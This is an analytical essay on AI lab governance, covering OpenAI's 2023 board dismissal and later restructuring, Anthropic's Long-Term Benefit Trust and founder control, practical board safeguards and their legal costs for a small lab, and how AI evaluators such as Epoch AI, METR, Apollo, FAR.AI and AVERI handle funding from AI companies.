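OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December to find out what had happened. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted that OpenAI did not publish their report, but the company released a summary.

According to OpenAI, the lawyers found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion and had described its reasons accurately. They attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust in Altman, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. They also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the directors had acted in a hurry, without making a full inquiry, warning the main people affected or letting Altman respond. The directors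 had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

Toner gave a more specific account in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She seems to give safety a larger role than the lawyers did, but the two accounts are fairly easy to reconcile. Directors can't oversee safety if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them, even if no dispute about safety set off the dismissal.

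The directors who commissioned the review had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, so they had an interest in the review finding that the deal was sound. They also decided how much of the findings to make public. Still, Bret Taylor, the new chair, reported that the old board had acted in good faith, an inconvenient finding for a company that had just reversed the old board's decision.

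### Why the board's authority wasn't enough

A dismissal works only if people accept the new leader. OpenAI's staff could have made the company nearly worthless by leaving, and Microsoft's offer made leaving easy. The staff also had a financial interest in Altman's return. A detailed explanation from the board might not have changed their minds, but without one, even employees who doubted Altman had nothing to weigh against losing their shares.

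Toner said the directors had kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them if he found out. Their fear was reasonable, but secrecy also prevented them from sounding out the staff, reassuring Microsoft or finding an interim chief executive who would stand by the decision, and OpenAI had two interim chief executives in three days.

The board may also have been wrong. People who worked with Altman every day might have judged him better than directors who saw him at meetings, and a board that nobody can resist can also enforce its mistakes. Whichever side was right, the equity and the job offers decided the outcome before anyone had properly examined the evidence.

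### OpenAI after the 2025 recapitalisation

After the review, OpenAI strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous hotline for staff and contractors, and added board committees, including one on mission and strategy. Altman rejoined the board, and three new outside directors joined it. The hotline addresses one weakness of the old board, which depended heavily on Altman for information.

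In October 2025, OpenAI changed its ownership structure with the agreement of the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The foundation's safety committee can require the company to hold back a model.

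The foundation therefore still has considerable formal power, but when the new structure began, all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board. If the company made a serious mistake, most of the people who could correct it would have to overrule a board they sit on. The attorneys general are more independent, and unlike directors, they don't need the company's staff to keep working.

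Their agreement with OpenAI may not be permanent. Fortune (2026) quotes one observer who wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked them to change it because the structure made a stock market listing difficult. OpenAI is reportedly considering a listing in 2027 (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). A listing would add many shareholders who stand to lose money if the foundation removes a popular chief executive.

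### How Anthropic's trust works

In an ordinary company, only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Anthropic argues in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this arrangement suits AI poorly, because the public bears much of the risk and has no say. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may put safety ahead of profit, but that status alone doesn't let anyone except shareholders replace directors who don't. The trust is meant to fill this gap by making directors satisfy people who own no shares if they want to keep their seats.

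The trust is supposed to have five trustees, none of whom may have a financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. They included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, and Zach Robinson, who was then running EV US. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the existing trustees choose new ones. Anthropic says they do so "in consultation with" the company.

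The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which has no economic value but lets it elect and remove certain directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. The board has since grown to seven. According to Anthropic, the trust's appointees became a majority in 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, joined the board. Anthropic must also notify the trust of certain actions that could significantly alter the company, but this notice doesn't give the trustees a veto.

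Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Its seven founders own only about 10% of the company, but a separate company that they control, Founder LLC, has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Wang, Kerber and Dastin (2026), in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, identified the three board seats that stockholders would elect after the listing. Chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the president and board chair, hold two of them, and the third was still to be filled. The main powers now work like this:

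| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Electing four of the seven directors | The trust |
| Electing the other three directors | Stockholders, with 50.1% of the votes under the founders' control |
| Hiring or dismissing the chief executive | The board |
| Choosing new trustees | Existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic |
| Changing the trust without its consent | A sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders |

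The founders normally decide by majority how to use their 50.1%, so any four of them can direct it. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company can take back the founders' share without paying for it. The trust would keep its own appointment rights if its stock were still in place.

### Whether the trust could win a dispute

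The trustees cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explained after the company filed its prospectus. But the four directors they elect could outvote the other three to dismiss the chief executive. If those four refused, the trustees could replace them, though the new directors might also refuse.

Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients in 2023 that what happened at OpenAI couldn't happen at his company. He was right that the trustees couldn't do the same in one video call. But the law professor Gillian Hadfield, who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that she could see a similar crisis happening there, even though stability was a key aim for the company. Her view fits the current structure better, now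 that the trust has its board majority.

Dismissing Dario Amodei would involve the same difficulties that OpenAI's board faced. Anthropic's founders have stayed together since they left OpenAI, several run important parts of the company, and other employees also own shares. The other six founders could resign with him, and the staff might follow. The trustees would have to persuade people who know far more about the company than they do, and at least two of the four current trustees run other organisations.

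The trust's control over the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

Critics have mostly worried about stockholders. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that Anthropic has not publicly shown that the trust could act against stockholders' wishes. It draws on the designers' own legal account. The company can enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Ordinary members of the public can't sue the trustees for neglecting their interests, whereas a charity's trustees at least answer to a public official.

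Stockholders can also change the trust without its consent if a large enough supermajority agrees, and the required majority increases as the trust gains power. Anthropic calls this a "failsafe" and says it is needed because the trust is an experiment that may need repairs. That is a fair reason, but the investors with the most votes may also be those with the most to lose from a delayed product. According to a paper that Fortune discusses, Anthropic's structure is preferable to OpenAI's, but investors can end the trust altogether. If the founders' new votes count towards the supermajority, they may make this harder for outside investors to do alone, and the founders' own view of the trust would matter more.

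So far, the trust's public record consists mainly of appointments. It took up its board majority within the four years Anthropic promised in 2023, which answers a reasonable doubt about whether it ever would. Its appointees include Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. These appointees have run large organisations, but that is little evidence of how they would vote if a safety concern threatened a major product. There is no public case of the trust removing a director or overruling the founders.

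Keeping the trustees independent has been harder than filling the board. In October, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) listed four trustees: Stubbs, former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, national security expert Richard Fontaine, and the trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, the only one left from the original five. The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge who had joined in January, left to become an Anthropic executive.

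A ban on owning shares does little for independence if a trustee can leave for a senior job at the company. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar went easy on Anthropic while he was a trustee, but the other trustees now know that such jobs are possible. A rule against working for the company for two years after leaving the trust would have kept Anthropic from hiring one candidate, and a small lab can add the same rule to its bylaws in one sentence.

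### What a small lab can copy at the start

A new lab's founders usually hold all the power and can give some of it away by signing a few documents. Later, they may need investors' consent, and employees may own shares whose value depends on the founders staying. Anthropic wrote a first version of its trust into its investment documents in 2021, two years before the trust was due to elect anyone, so later investors knew about it when they bought shares.

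A nonprofit has no shareholders, so it doesn't need special classes of stock, a trust to hold them, supermajority rules or public benefit status. Its board normally elects its own successors. But it should check whether its founder or another organisation is its legal "member", with the power to replace the board, as EV UK once was for EV US. A main funder can also put much the same pressure on the board as Microsoft did, and the example organisation could have to close after a dismissal that its grantmaker opposed.

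#### Access to staff

OpenAI's directors had heard complaints about management, but they badly misjudged how employees would react to the dismissal. In a group of 12, the two outside directors can between them talk privately with everyone for half an hour a year. This takes six hours each of staff and director time, or about $1,500 at $125 an hour. The directors will hear some gossip and a few grievances that don't deserve action, but they will also learn whether the chief executive's account of the organisation resembles everyone else's.

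#### Control over succession

By default, the insiders on a nonprofit's board can vote on who replaces an outsider. If there are two outside directors, the bylaws could instead let them nominate their own successors, and require the agreement of one before the board removes the other. The chief executive should be able to comment on candidates but not veto them. Outsiders who always choose their friends will eventually make a poor check, so fixed terms and a staff interview with each candidate would help.

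#### Separate legal advice

The organisation's usual lawyer legally works for the organisation, but in practice she takes most of her instructions from the chief executive and may want to keep the client. The outside directors should be able to spend up to a fixed sum on their own lawyer without the chief executive's approval. They should choose this lawyer before they need one, because a sudden search for an employment lawyer is hard to keep quiet in a small field.

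#### Written grounds for removal

American boards can often dismiss a chief executive without giving a reason, depending on the contract and state law. A written list of grounds for dismissal is still useful because staff and funders are more likely to accept a dismissal based on an existing rule. The list might include misleading the board about something important, hiding a conflict of interest, and punishing someone for raising a concern. It should also say that the board can act for other reasons, or the chief executive's lawyer may argue that the list is complete. In Britain, employees with enough service can challenge an unfair dismissal, so the procedure also matters legally.

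A board will find it hard to explain a general loss of trust in the chief executive to staff who still trust her. So whenever she gives the board materially wrong information, the minutes should record what she said, what turned out to be true and how she explained the difference. One entry will usually be an honest mistake, but six over two years would give the board evidence to show the staff.

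The contract should also let the board put the chief executive on paid leave for a few weeks while an outsider investigates. This partly solves the problem Toner described, because the board can act without warning and still hear the other side before making a final decision. A determined chief executive could still rally her supporters while on leave, though they would find it harder to argue that she had been denied a hearing.

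#### A plan for the days after a dismissal

The outside directors could keep a short written plan and update it each year:

1. Before the vote, their lawyer checks the meeting rules, the number of votes needed and the chief executive's contract. She also checks whether any grant agreement lets the funder stop paying if a named leader leaves.
2. A person who knows the reasons for the dismissal has agreed to act as interim chief executive.
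3. At least two people besides the chief executive can make payments and control the email, website and computing accounts.
4. Within an hour of telling the chief executive, one director speaks to all the staff and another rings the main grantmaker.
5. Over the next two days, the directors meet each employee alone and answer as many questions as the law allows.
6. Within two weeks, the board gives staff and funders a written explanation, which its lawyer has checked for defamation and breaches of confidence.

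The second step may be the hardest in a small group, where the obvious deputy is often the chief executive's closest friend. An outside director could do the job for a month if necessary, though she should then stop voting on the chief executive's case.

### The legal cost

Anthropic had help from a Yale law professor, lawyers at Wilson Sonsini and two advisers from Harvard Law School. A small nonprofit needs far less help. The estimate below assumes a lawyer who charges $500 an hour and starts from standard documents.

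| Legal work | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bylaws on choosing and removing outside directors, including the ban on later jobs | 8 | $4,000 |
| Chief executive's contract, with grounds for removal and paid leave | 8 | $4,000 |
| Rules on directors' access to staff and protection from retaliation | 3 | $1,500 |
| Agreement with the outside directors' own lawyer | 3 | $1,500 |
| Review of the dismissal plan | 4 | $2,000 |
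| Total | 26 | $13,000 |

At $300 to $800 an hour, the same work would cost between $7,800 and $20,800. Another 40 hours of staff and directors' time would add $5,000, so the example organisation should expect to spend about $18,000, or 0.7% of its annual budget. It would pay most of this only once. If the chief executive already has a contract, she will have to agree to the new terms, which is another reason to settle them when she is hired or when the organisation is new.

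An actual dismissal would cost much more. Eighty hours of work by the outside directors' lawyer would cost $40,000, not counting any severance pay or investigation. The board should approve this sum in advance, because a chief executive who controls the budget could otherwise refuse to pay for the advice.

A lab that plans to take investors could set up a small version of Anthropic's trust, but drafting it would cost $90,000 to $180,000 if specialist lawyers charged $900 an hour and needed 100 to 200 hours. That is a lot for a company with 12 staff, and the trustees would still need time and information to do their job. A cheaper alternative is to reserve two board seats for outsiders before the first investment and let them choose their own successors. Investors might later insist on changing this arrangement, but they would have to ask openly.

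## Money from AI companies: Epoch AI discloses it, METR refuses it

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff risked losing the value of their shares, and Microsoft was offering them jobs. An AI company can gain similar influence over a group it doesn't own by paying for its work, lending it unreleased models or employing its donors. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and builds tests for AI models, accepts money from AI companies and has disclosed more about its sponsors since a dispute over secrecy in January 2025. METR refuses such money, although it still uses free tokens from companies it assesses.

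### The FrontierMath contract

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch built to measure what AI models can do. More than 60 mathematicians contributed. The test is of little use if the models have already seen the answers, so contributors signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch told them not to email the problems. Many contributors assumed that no AI company would see the solutions.

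The technology investor Nat Friedman had funded a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders for the full benchmark and reached a deal with OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them.
- OpenAI can see the problems and their solutions, apart from the solutions to a holdout set of 50.
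- Epoch can test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.
- Epoch needed OpenAI's permission before telling the public that OpenAI was involved.

Epoch asked for that permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI didn't give it until shortly before announcing its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI said o3 had solved about a quarter of the problems. Epoch updated its paper to thank OpenAI for its support, but didn't mention that OpenAI owned the problems or had most of the solutions. Epoch published those facts in January, after critics started asking about them.

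The delay affected how people could interpret the result. Epoch was still finishing the holdout set, so OpenAI had reported a score on a test whose answers it held, and nobody outside the company had checked the score. One of Epoch's leaders said OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on the problems. But a company can benefit from a test without training on it, by running it on many versions of a model and keeping the changes that raise the score, which OpenAI's competitors couldn't do.

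None of this shows that OpenAI misused the problems. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of OpenAI's o3 model itself and reported a score of about 10%. That version differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, which had probably been given more computing power, so the gap between the scores isn't evidence of cheating. Epoch's decision to publish its score is some evidence that it would report a result its sponsor didn't like.

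Epoch's treatment of the mathematicians is harder to defend. The contract stopped Epoch from naming OpenAI, but Epoch acknowledges that it could have told contributors that an AI company was paying. It told only some of them. A mathematician who wasn't told, and who thought she was helping to build an early warning of dangerous AI, had no chance to decline to help an AI company measure its progress, as she might well have done. Epoch admitted that its communication "should have been more systematic and transparent". The leader who described the verbal promise said Epoch should have made openness with contributors a non-negotiable term.

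A group has most of its bargaining power before it signs a contract. When Epoch later asked to name its sponsor, OpenAI had no particular reason to hurry. A small group in the same position should have the contract include the right to name the funder from the day the project becomes public, the right to tell contributors who will own and see their work, a written promise about training, and a holdout set that exists before the funder sees anything.

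### What Epoch publishes now

Epoch promised that future contributors could learn about industry funding and data access before taking part, and that it would disclose both publicly without being asked. It continued to accept industry money, and OpenAI had already commissioned another set of even harder problems.

Epoch AI's *Funders* page now lists clients as well as donors. In November 2026 it listed three pieces of work for OpenAI: the original FrontierMath benchmark, an audit of its data and a tool for checking answers to open problems. Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic also appear, along with government bodies and investment firms. Before taking on a partner, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial control over anything publishable and whether the work will be made public. It aims to charge at least as much as an industry consultant would, so that donations don't subsidise its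 clients.

The page gives amounts for most donations:

| Donor | Listed since 2022 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47,845,707 | 95.6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 | 1.3% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | 1.2% |
| Five others together | $965,000 | 1.9% |
| Total | $50,056,707 | 100% |

A single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 makes up nearly half of the total. The list leaves out donations below $70,000 (the size of a grant from Schmidt Sciences) and every fee that a company or government paid. Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch's whole income must therefore be lower than 95.6%, but outsiders can't tell by how much. They also can't tell whether OpenAI's commissions made up 2% or 20% of Epoch's income, and that share matters more than the fact that OpenAI was a client. Clients may object to Epoch publishing individual fees, but Epoch could state in one sentence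 what share of its income comes from AI companies combined.

Epoch also discloses that it invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. It reasons that the stocks would do well in the scenarios where its work matters most, giving it more to spend then. The hedge is sensible, but it gives Epoch a small stake in an industry whose products it scores. Epoch could get most of the same benefit from a fund that excludes the developers it tests.

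### What METR refuses

METR's main product is its assessments of companies, and people have little reason to read them if they suspect METR of favoring those companies. METR calls accurate and impartial assessments its highest priority, and its rules cover several ways a company might influence them.

#### Payments from companies

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies. It relies on donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. Its work benefits the companies in some sense, but it does not charge them. METR's *Why donate?* says independent funding has been crucial to its freedom to choose research directions. A paying client can influence an evaluator before there are any findings to soften, by choosing which studies to commission.

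#### Donations from their employees

METR won't take donations "made by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies. The words "at the direction of" are needed because many wealthy people give through donor-advised funds. The donor gives money to a sponsoring charity and later recommends where it should go, but the charity makes the final donation. Without those words, METR could accept a million dollars from an Anthropic engineer's fund and truthfully say that the money came from a charity.

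Barnes earlier described a looser rule, under which METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. People whose savings depended on the companies could then have supplied 49% of METR's budget. A complete ban is cruder, but METR no longer has to justify where it set the limit.

The ban METR describes to donors doesn't mention investors. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose grants Jaan Tallinn helps fund. According to Anthropic's May 2021 announcement, Tallinn led its first investment round and Schmidt took part. Both made their fortunes elsewhere, and they may since have sold or given away their stakes. But an early investor can stand to gain or lose much more from a company than most of its engineers do, so a rule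 based on share ownership would be more consistent than one based on employment.

#### Staff with ties to the companies

Many of the people best able to test a frontier model have worked for a company that makes one. Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* names two recent recruits, Joe Benton from Anthropic and Josh Engels from DeepMind. People with this background may have friends at their old employer, hope to return to it, or still own its shares.

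METR commits to reducing conflicts of interest where it can and to disclosing the rest in the assessment they affect. Disclosure in the assessment itself is useful because few readers will look up a general policy to find out whether the lead author used to work for the company being assessed.

The obvious remedies for shares are to sell them or to keep their owner out of that company's assessments. Someone who left Anthropic this year may not be able to sell yet. Keeping people out is harder in a small organisation. If three of the example organisation's 12 staff owned shares in the same company, it might have nobody left who could check their colleagues' work on that company's models. Refusing to hire anyone with a tie would create an even bigger staffing problem. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Barnes said METR has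 struggled to hire enough researchers even with the money it has raised.

#### Critics and donors

People still dispute METR's independence, even though it refuses the companies' money. After Dario Amodei proposed METR as an outside evaluator in September 2026, journalists started looking into who was behind it. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) pointed to the former lab employees on its staff and to funders linked to effective altruism. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics had attacked several evaluators over their ties to effective altruism. METR's rules weren't written to address that complaint. Many people at Anthropic and many of METR's donors share the same worries about AI, and would even if no money passed between them.

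The refusal doesn't seem to have left METR short of money. On its *Updates* page, METR reports commitments of around $71 million over six months in 2026. But METR is probably the best-known evaluator, and some donors may give to it because it refuses AI companies' money. A new group with the same policy and no reputation shouldn't expect the same result.

### Free models and free tokens

AI companies charge for model use by the token, a unit of text roughly the length of a short word. METR says it uses "significant free tokens" from the companies for evaluations, research and engineering. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens.

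Tokens for testing a company's own model are hard to object to, since the test couldn't happen without the model. Tokens for ordinary engineering are closer to a donation, because METR would otherwise have to pay for software help. METR could probably afford to buy the engineering tokens. A rough dollar value would also help readers, since "significant" could mean that the companies are saving METR the cost of one engineer or of twenty.

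Access to unreleased models is a more serious dependence because METR can't buy it elsewhere. METR's *Featured Research* page lists 15 model evaluations and marks 12 as partnerships with the developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models. METR worked with the developer on every listed evaluation of a closed American model. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an earlier post, said that METR's role as an auditor would depend partly on whether the companies were keen to work with it and would give it the access it needed. At that time METR had no formal arrangements with any of them.

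Access also restricts what METR's staff can say. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) quotes an internal policy under which staff should not comment on labs based on non-public information. They can say that a company's published safety policy lacks something METR recommends, but outside official communications they should avoid saying that no lab has anything close to a certain capability. The rule makes sense because a casual remark from someone who has seen an unreleased model could reveal a secret. But it also means that the outsiders who know the most about the companies must be unusually careful when talking about them, and may be less frank with journalists than people who know much less.

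METR still depends on the companies, more heavily than its funding rules suggest. A company that dislikes a report can't cut METR's salary budget, but it can decide that its next model is too sensitive to share. METR has kept publishing reviews that point out weaknesses in companies' safety work, which suggests that this risk hasn't silenced it. The reviews are weaker evidence about whether METR leaves some criticisms out.

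The example organisation could reduce the same dependence by asking for a written agreement that gives it access for a fixed period and bars the company from ending that access because of a finding. It should also reserve the right to announce that a company has refused or withdrawn access. A company embarrassed by a bad report would then risk further embarrassment if it cut off access in response.

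### Why others take some of the money

Three other organisations that work on evaluation have rules somewhere between Epoch's and METR's.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their users, generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be compensated fairly and that the field should model itself on larger, well-established industries. That argument has some force, because if every evaluator worked for free, charities would be paying for safety tests at some of the richest companies in the world, and the amount of testing would depend on donors' generosity.

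Apollo won't accept payment that depends on the outcome of its work. It also refuses other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. The ban on investments became more important in January 2026, when Apollo announced it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, which can sell shares.

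These rules cover the fee for the current job but can do little about future work. A company can pay the full fee for an unwelcome report, as the contract requires, and hire someone else next time.

FAR.AI also charges developers, which it says it does to avoid subsidising private companies. To protect its independence, it limits revenue from for-profit developers to 10% of its total annual revenue. In *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI says it will disclose the fraction of its revenue that comes from this work, a figure missing from Epoch's page. A group that gets 90% of its income elsewhere can survive losing all these clients, so the cap partly solves the problem of depending on them for the next job.

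FAR.AI keeps the right to publish insights that don't reveal confidential information, and has turned down contracts that would have restricted that right. It may delay publication for safety, for example while a company fixes a vulnerability, but not to protect a company from its competitors. Its non-disclosure agreements often prevent it from discussing tests of unreleased models, but it refuses to sign anything that would limit its comments on publicly available models.

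The cap also covers charities acting on behalf of developers. The OpenAI Foundation now makes large grants, so FAR.AI may soon have to decide whether a grant from the foundation counts as philanthropy or as OpenAI's money.

AVERI is a think tank that promotes outside audits of AI companies. Its co-founder Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that its funders include several non-executive employees and former employees of frontier companies, and that no donor supplies a majority of its funding. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have also offered it credits for using their models.

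Excluding executives is reasonable if the main worry is that donors will buy favourable judgements, since ordinary engineers don't decide which auditors get access. AVERI also mostly works on how audits should be done and runs only a few pilots, so it makes fewer judgements that a donor could try to buy. Its least obvious conflict of interest may involve insurance, because one of its funders is the AI Underwriting Company and AVERI wants insurers to consider audits when they set prices.

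| Organisation | What it takes from AI companies or their staff | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Commissions | Discloses sponsors and their access to data |
| METR | Free tokens and model access | No company funding or employees' gifts |
| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees | No outcome-based pay, other grants or investments |
| FAR.AI | Market-rate fees | 10% of revenue |
| AVERI | Gifts from non-executive staff; offers of model credits | No majority donor |

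### Does disclosure correct bias?

Epoch's policy relies on readers adjusting for possible bias once they know who paid. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested that idea with students in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), and the results were discouraging.

Some students, the estimators, guessed the value of coins in a jar that they saw briefly and from a distance. Others, the advisers, could study the jar closely before suggesting a figure. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed high. The researchers told some estimators that their adviser earned more for high guesses and hid this from others.

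| How advisers earned more | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guesses, hidden from estimators | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High guesses, disclosed to estimators | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers with a disclosed conflict suggested $4.00 more, on average, than advisers with a hidden one. Estimators became more sceptical, but their guesses still rose by $1.33, and they earned less than estimators who didn't know about the conflict. The researchers suggested that advisers may have exaggerated more to offset the scepticism they expected, and may also have felt that exaggerating was fair once the other person had been warned.

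The second explanation is more worrying for a group that believes its mission is urgent. Its staff could come to treat a conflict of interest as dealt with because the group has disclosed it on its website, and then feel less need to argue about whether a sentence is too kind to the sponsor.

The coin-jar experiment differs from publishing a benchmark, though, because the students were strangers with small sums at stake and the advisers had no reputation to protect. In a later experiment, Bryan Church and Xi Kuang let the people receiving advice pay to punish their advisers, and found that disclosure then reduced the bias (*Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, 2009). Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters used another advice game and found that disclosure neither harmed nor helped (*Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps*, 2013). So disclosure isn't always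 harmful, and the harm may depend on whether advisers lose anything by misleading people.

Sunita Sah and Loewenstein changed the setup further in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) by letting advisers choose whether to have a conflict. Advisers who knew they would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to turn it down, and gave better advice as a result. This is probably the best experimental argument for Epoch's rules. If Epoch had known in early 2024 that it would have to describe the whole OpenAI contract to every contributor, it might have bargained harder or found another funder.

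Experiments on expert readers give less reason for optimism. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent 503 doctors summaries of trials of invented drugs, and 269 replied. The trials differed in rigor and in who had funded them. The odds of a doctor being willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a drug company had funded the trial as when the US National Institutes of Health had. The doctors discounted careful industry trials about as much as careless ones.

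Leslie John and colleagues found almost the opposite problem in *Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review* (2019), which was that disclosure had no clear effect on reviewers' ratings. In their randomised trial at a medical journal, covering about 3,000 reviews of real manuscripts, only some reviewers saw the authors' conflicts of interest before judging the paper. The average rating on a five-point scale was 2.74 with disclosure and 2.70 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

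Doctors who read short summaries discounted good research too heavily for its funding, while reviewers who read whole manuscripts applied no noticeable discount. Neither group could know how much the money had changed the particular study, and readers can't learn that from a line like "OpenAI funded this benchmark" either. They would learn more from the contract terms, such as who holds the benchmark's answers and who can block publication. Epoch now promises to disclose data access as well as sponsorship, which makes its rules considerably more useful than an ordinary acknowledgement.

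Disclosure therefore seems to work mainly by making groups more careful about what money they accept, and it can do that only if someone might object and the group would care. The clause that let OpenAI decide when Epoch could name it as a funder removed that pressure during the months when it would have been most useful.

### When AI company employees start giving

METR's ban on gifts from AI company employees cost it fairly little when few of them had much to give. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* describes pay packages that often reach the high hundreds of thousands of dollars and occasionally several million, and says employees have pledged to donate much of their spare money. Anthropic's stock market listing adds far larger sums, most of which won't be available before spring 2027. Some of the people with that money work on AI safety and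 know which small groups they want to help.

The donations should be safer than FTX's in one respect. Transformer reports an argument that recipients wouldn't have to return past gifts even if the whole industry collapsed, because employees earned their shares legitimately at a company with a real product and revenue. Future gifts could still shrink quickly. A group that relied on Anthropic's employees would also have a financial interest in the company's share price. If its donors held $1 billion in Anthropic shares, a damaging report that lowered the price by 2% would reduce the value of their holdings by $20 million.

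None of those donors would need to complain, because the group's director would know who was paying next year's salaries, as EV's trustees did in 2022.

AVERI's rule that no donor may supply a majority of its funding applies to each donor separately. Under a similar rule, 40 engineers from one company could together supply 60% of a group's budget. A small group should add up the fees and gifts connected to each company and limit the total.

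A rule about employees also stops applying when somebody resigns. An engineer who left Anthropic last month with $30 million in shares has about the same financial interest in the company as she did before she left. To cover people like her and early investors, a group could ask its donors whether they own a substantial stake in a company it assesses, though this is only worth the trouble for large donors.

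Pooled funds make it harder to see where money comes from. An AI company employee might give $5 million to a fund that supports 30 AI safety groups, and the fund's staff would decide which groups received it. This is much safer than a direct gift because the donor can't reward or punish a particular group. But if most of a fund's money came from one company's shareholders, its staff would have a reason to please those shareholders. METR takes money from pooled funds such as Longview's, and it could reasonably ask them once a year what proportion comes from people with large holdings in frontier AI companies.

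Besides losing the money, a group that refuses every gift from AI company staff may protect itself from Anthropic's influence but stay dependent on Moskovitz. For groups that rely on Coefficient Giving, Anthropic's employees may be the largest new source of donations for years. Epoch has taken commissions from several AI companies but still gets nearly all its listed donations from one grantmaker.

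Whether a group should accept this money depends largely on what it does. A group that evaluates Anthropic's models has a strong reason to refuse gifts from Anthropic's employees. A group that studies the mathematics of agency, or trains students, has fewer opportunities to favour Anthropic, and could accept the same money if it disclosed and capped it. Either group should write its rule before the first large offer arrives, because $2 million is much harder to refuse once the offer is real and would pay for the whole team until next winter.

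### What each policy would cost the example organisation

Suppose an AI company offers the example organisation $250,000 a year to test its models, and the company's employees offer another $150,000 in donations. Both sums would be in addition to the present $2.5 million. The lawyer charges $500 an hour, and staff time costs $125 an hour as before.

| Item in the first year | Accept and disclose | Refuse |
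|---|---|---|
| Writing the policy, 16 staff hours | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Legal review of the contract, 4 hours | $2,000 | none |
| Funder page and notices to contributors, 24 or 8 staff hours | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| Checking large donors and staff shareholdings, 20 staff hours | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Company fees forgone | none | $250,000 |
| Employees' gifts forgone | none | $150,000 |
| Total | $9,500 | $405,500 |

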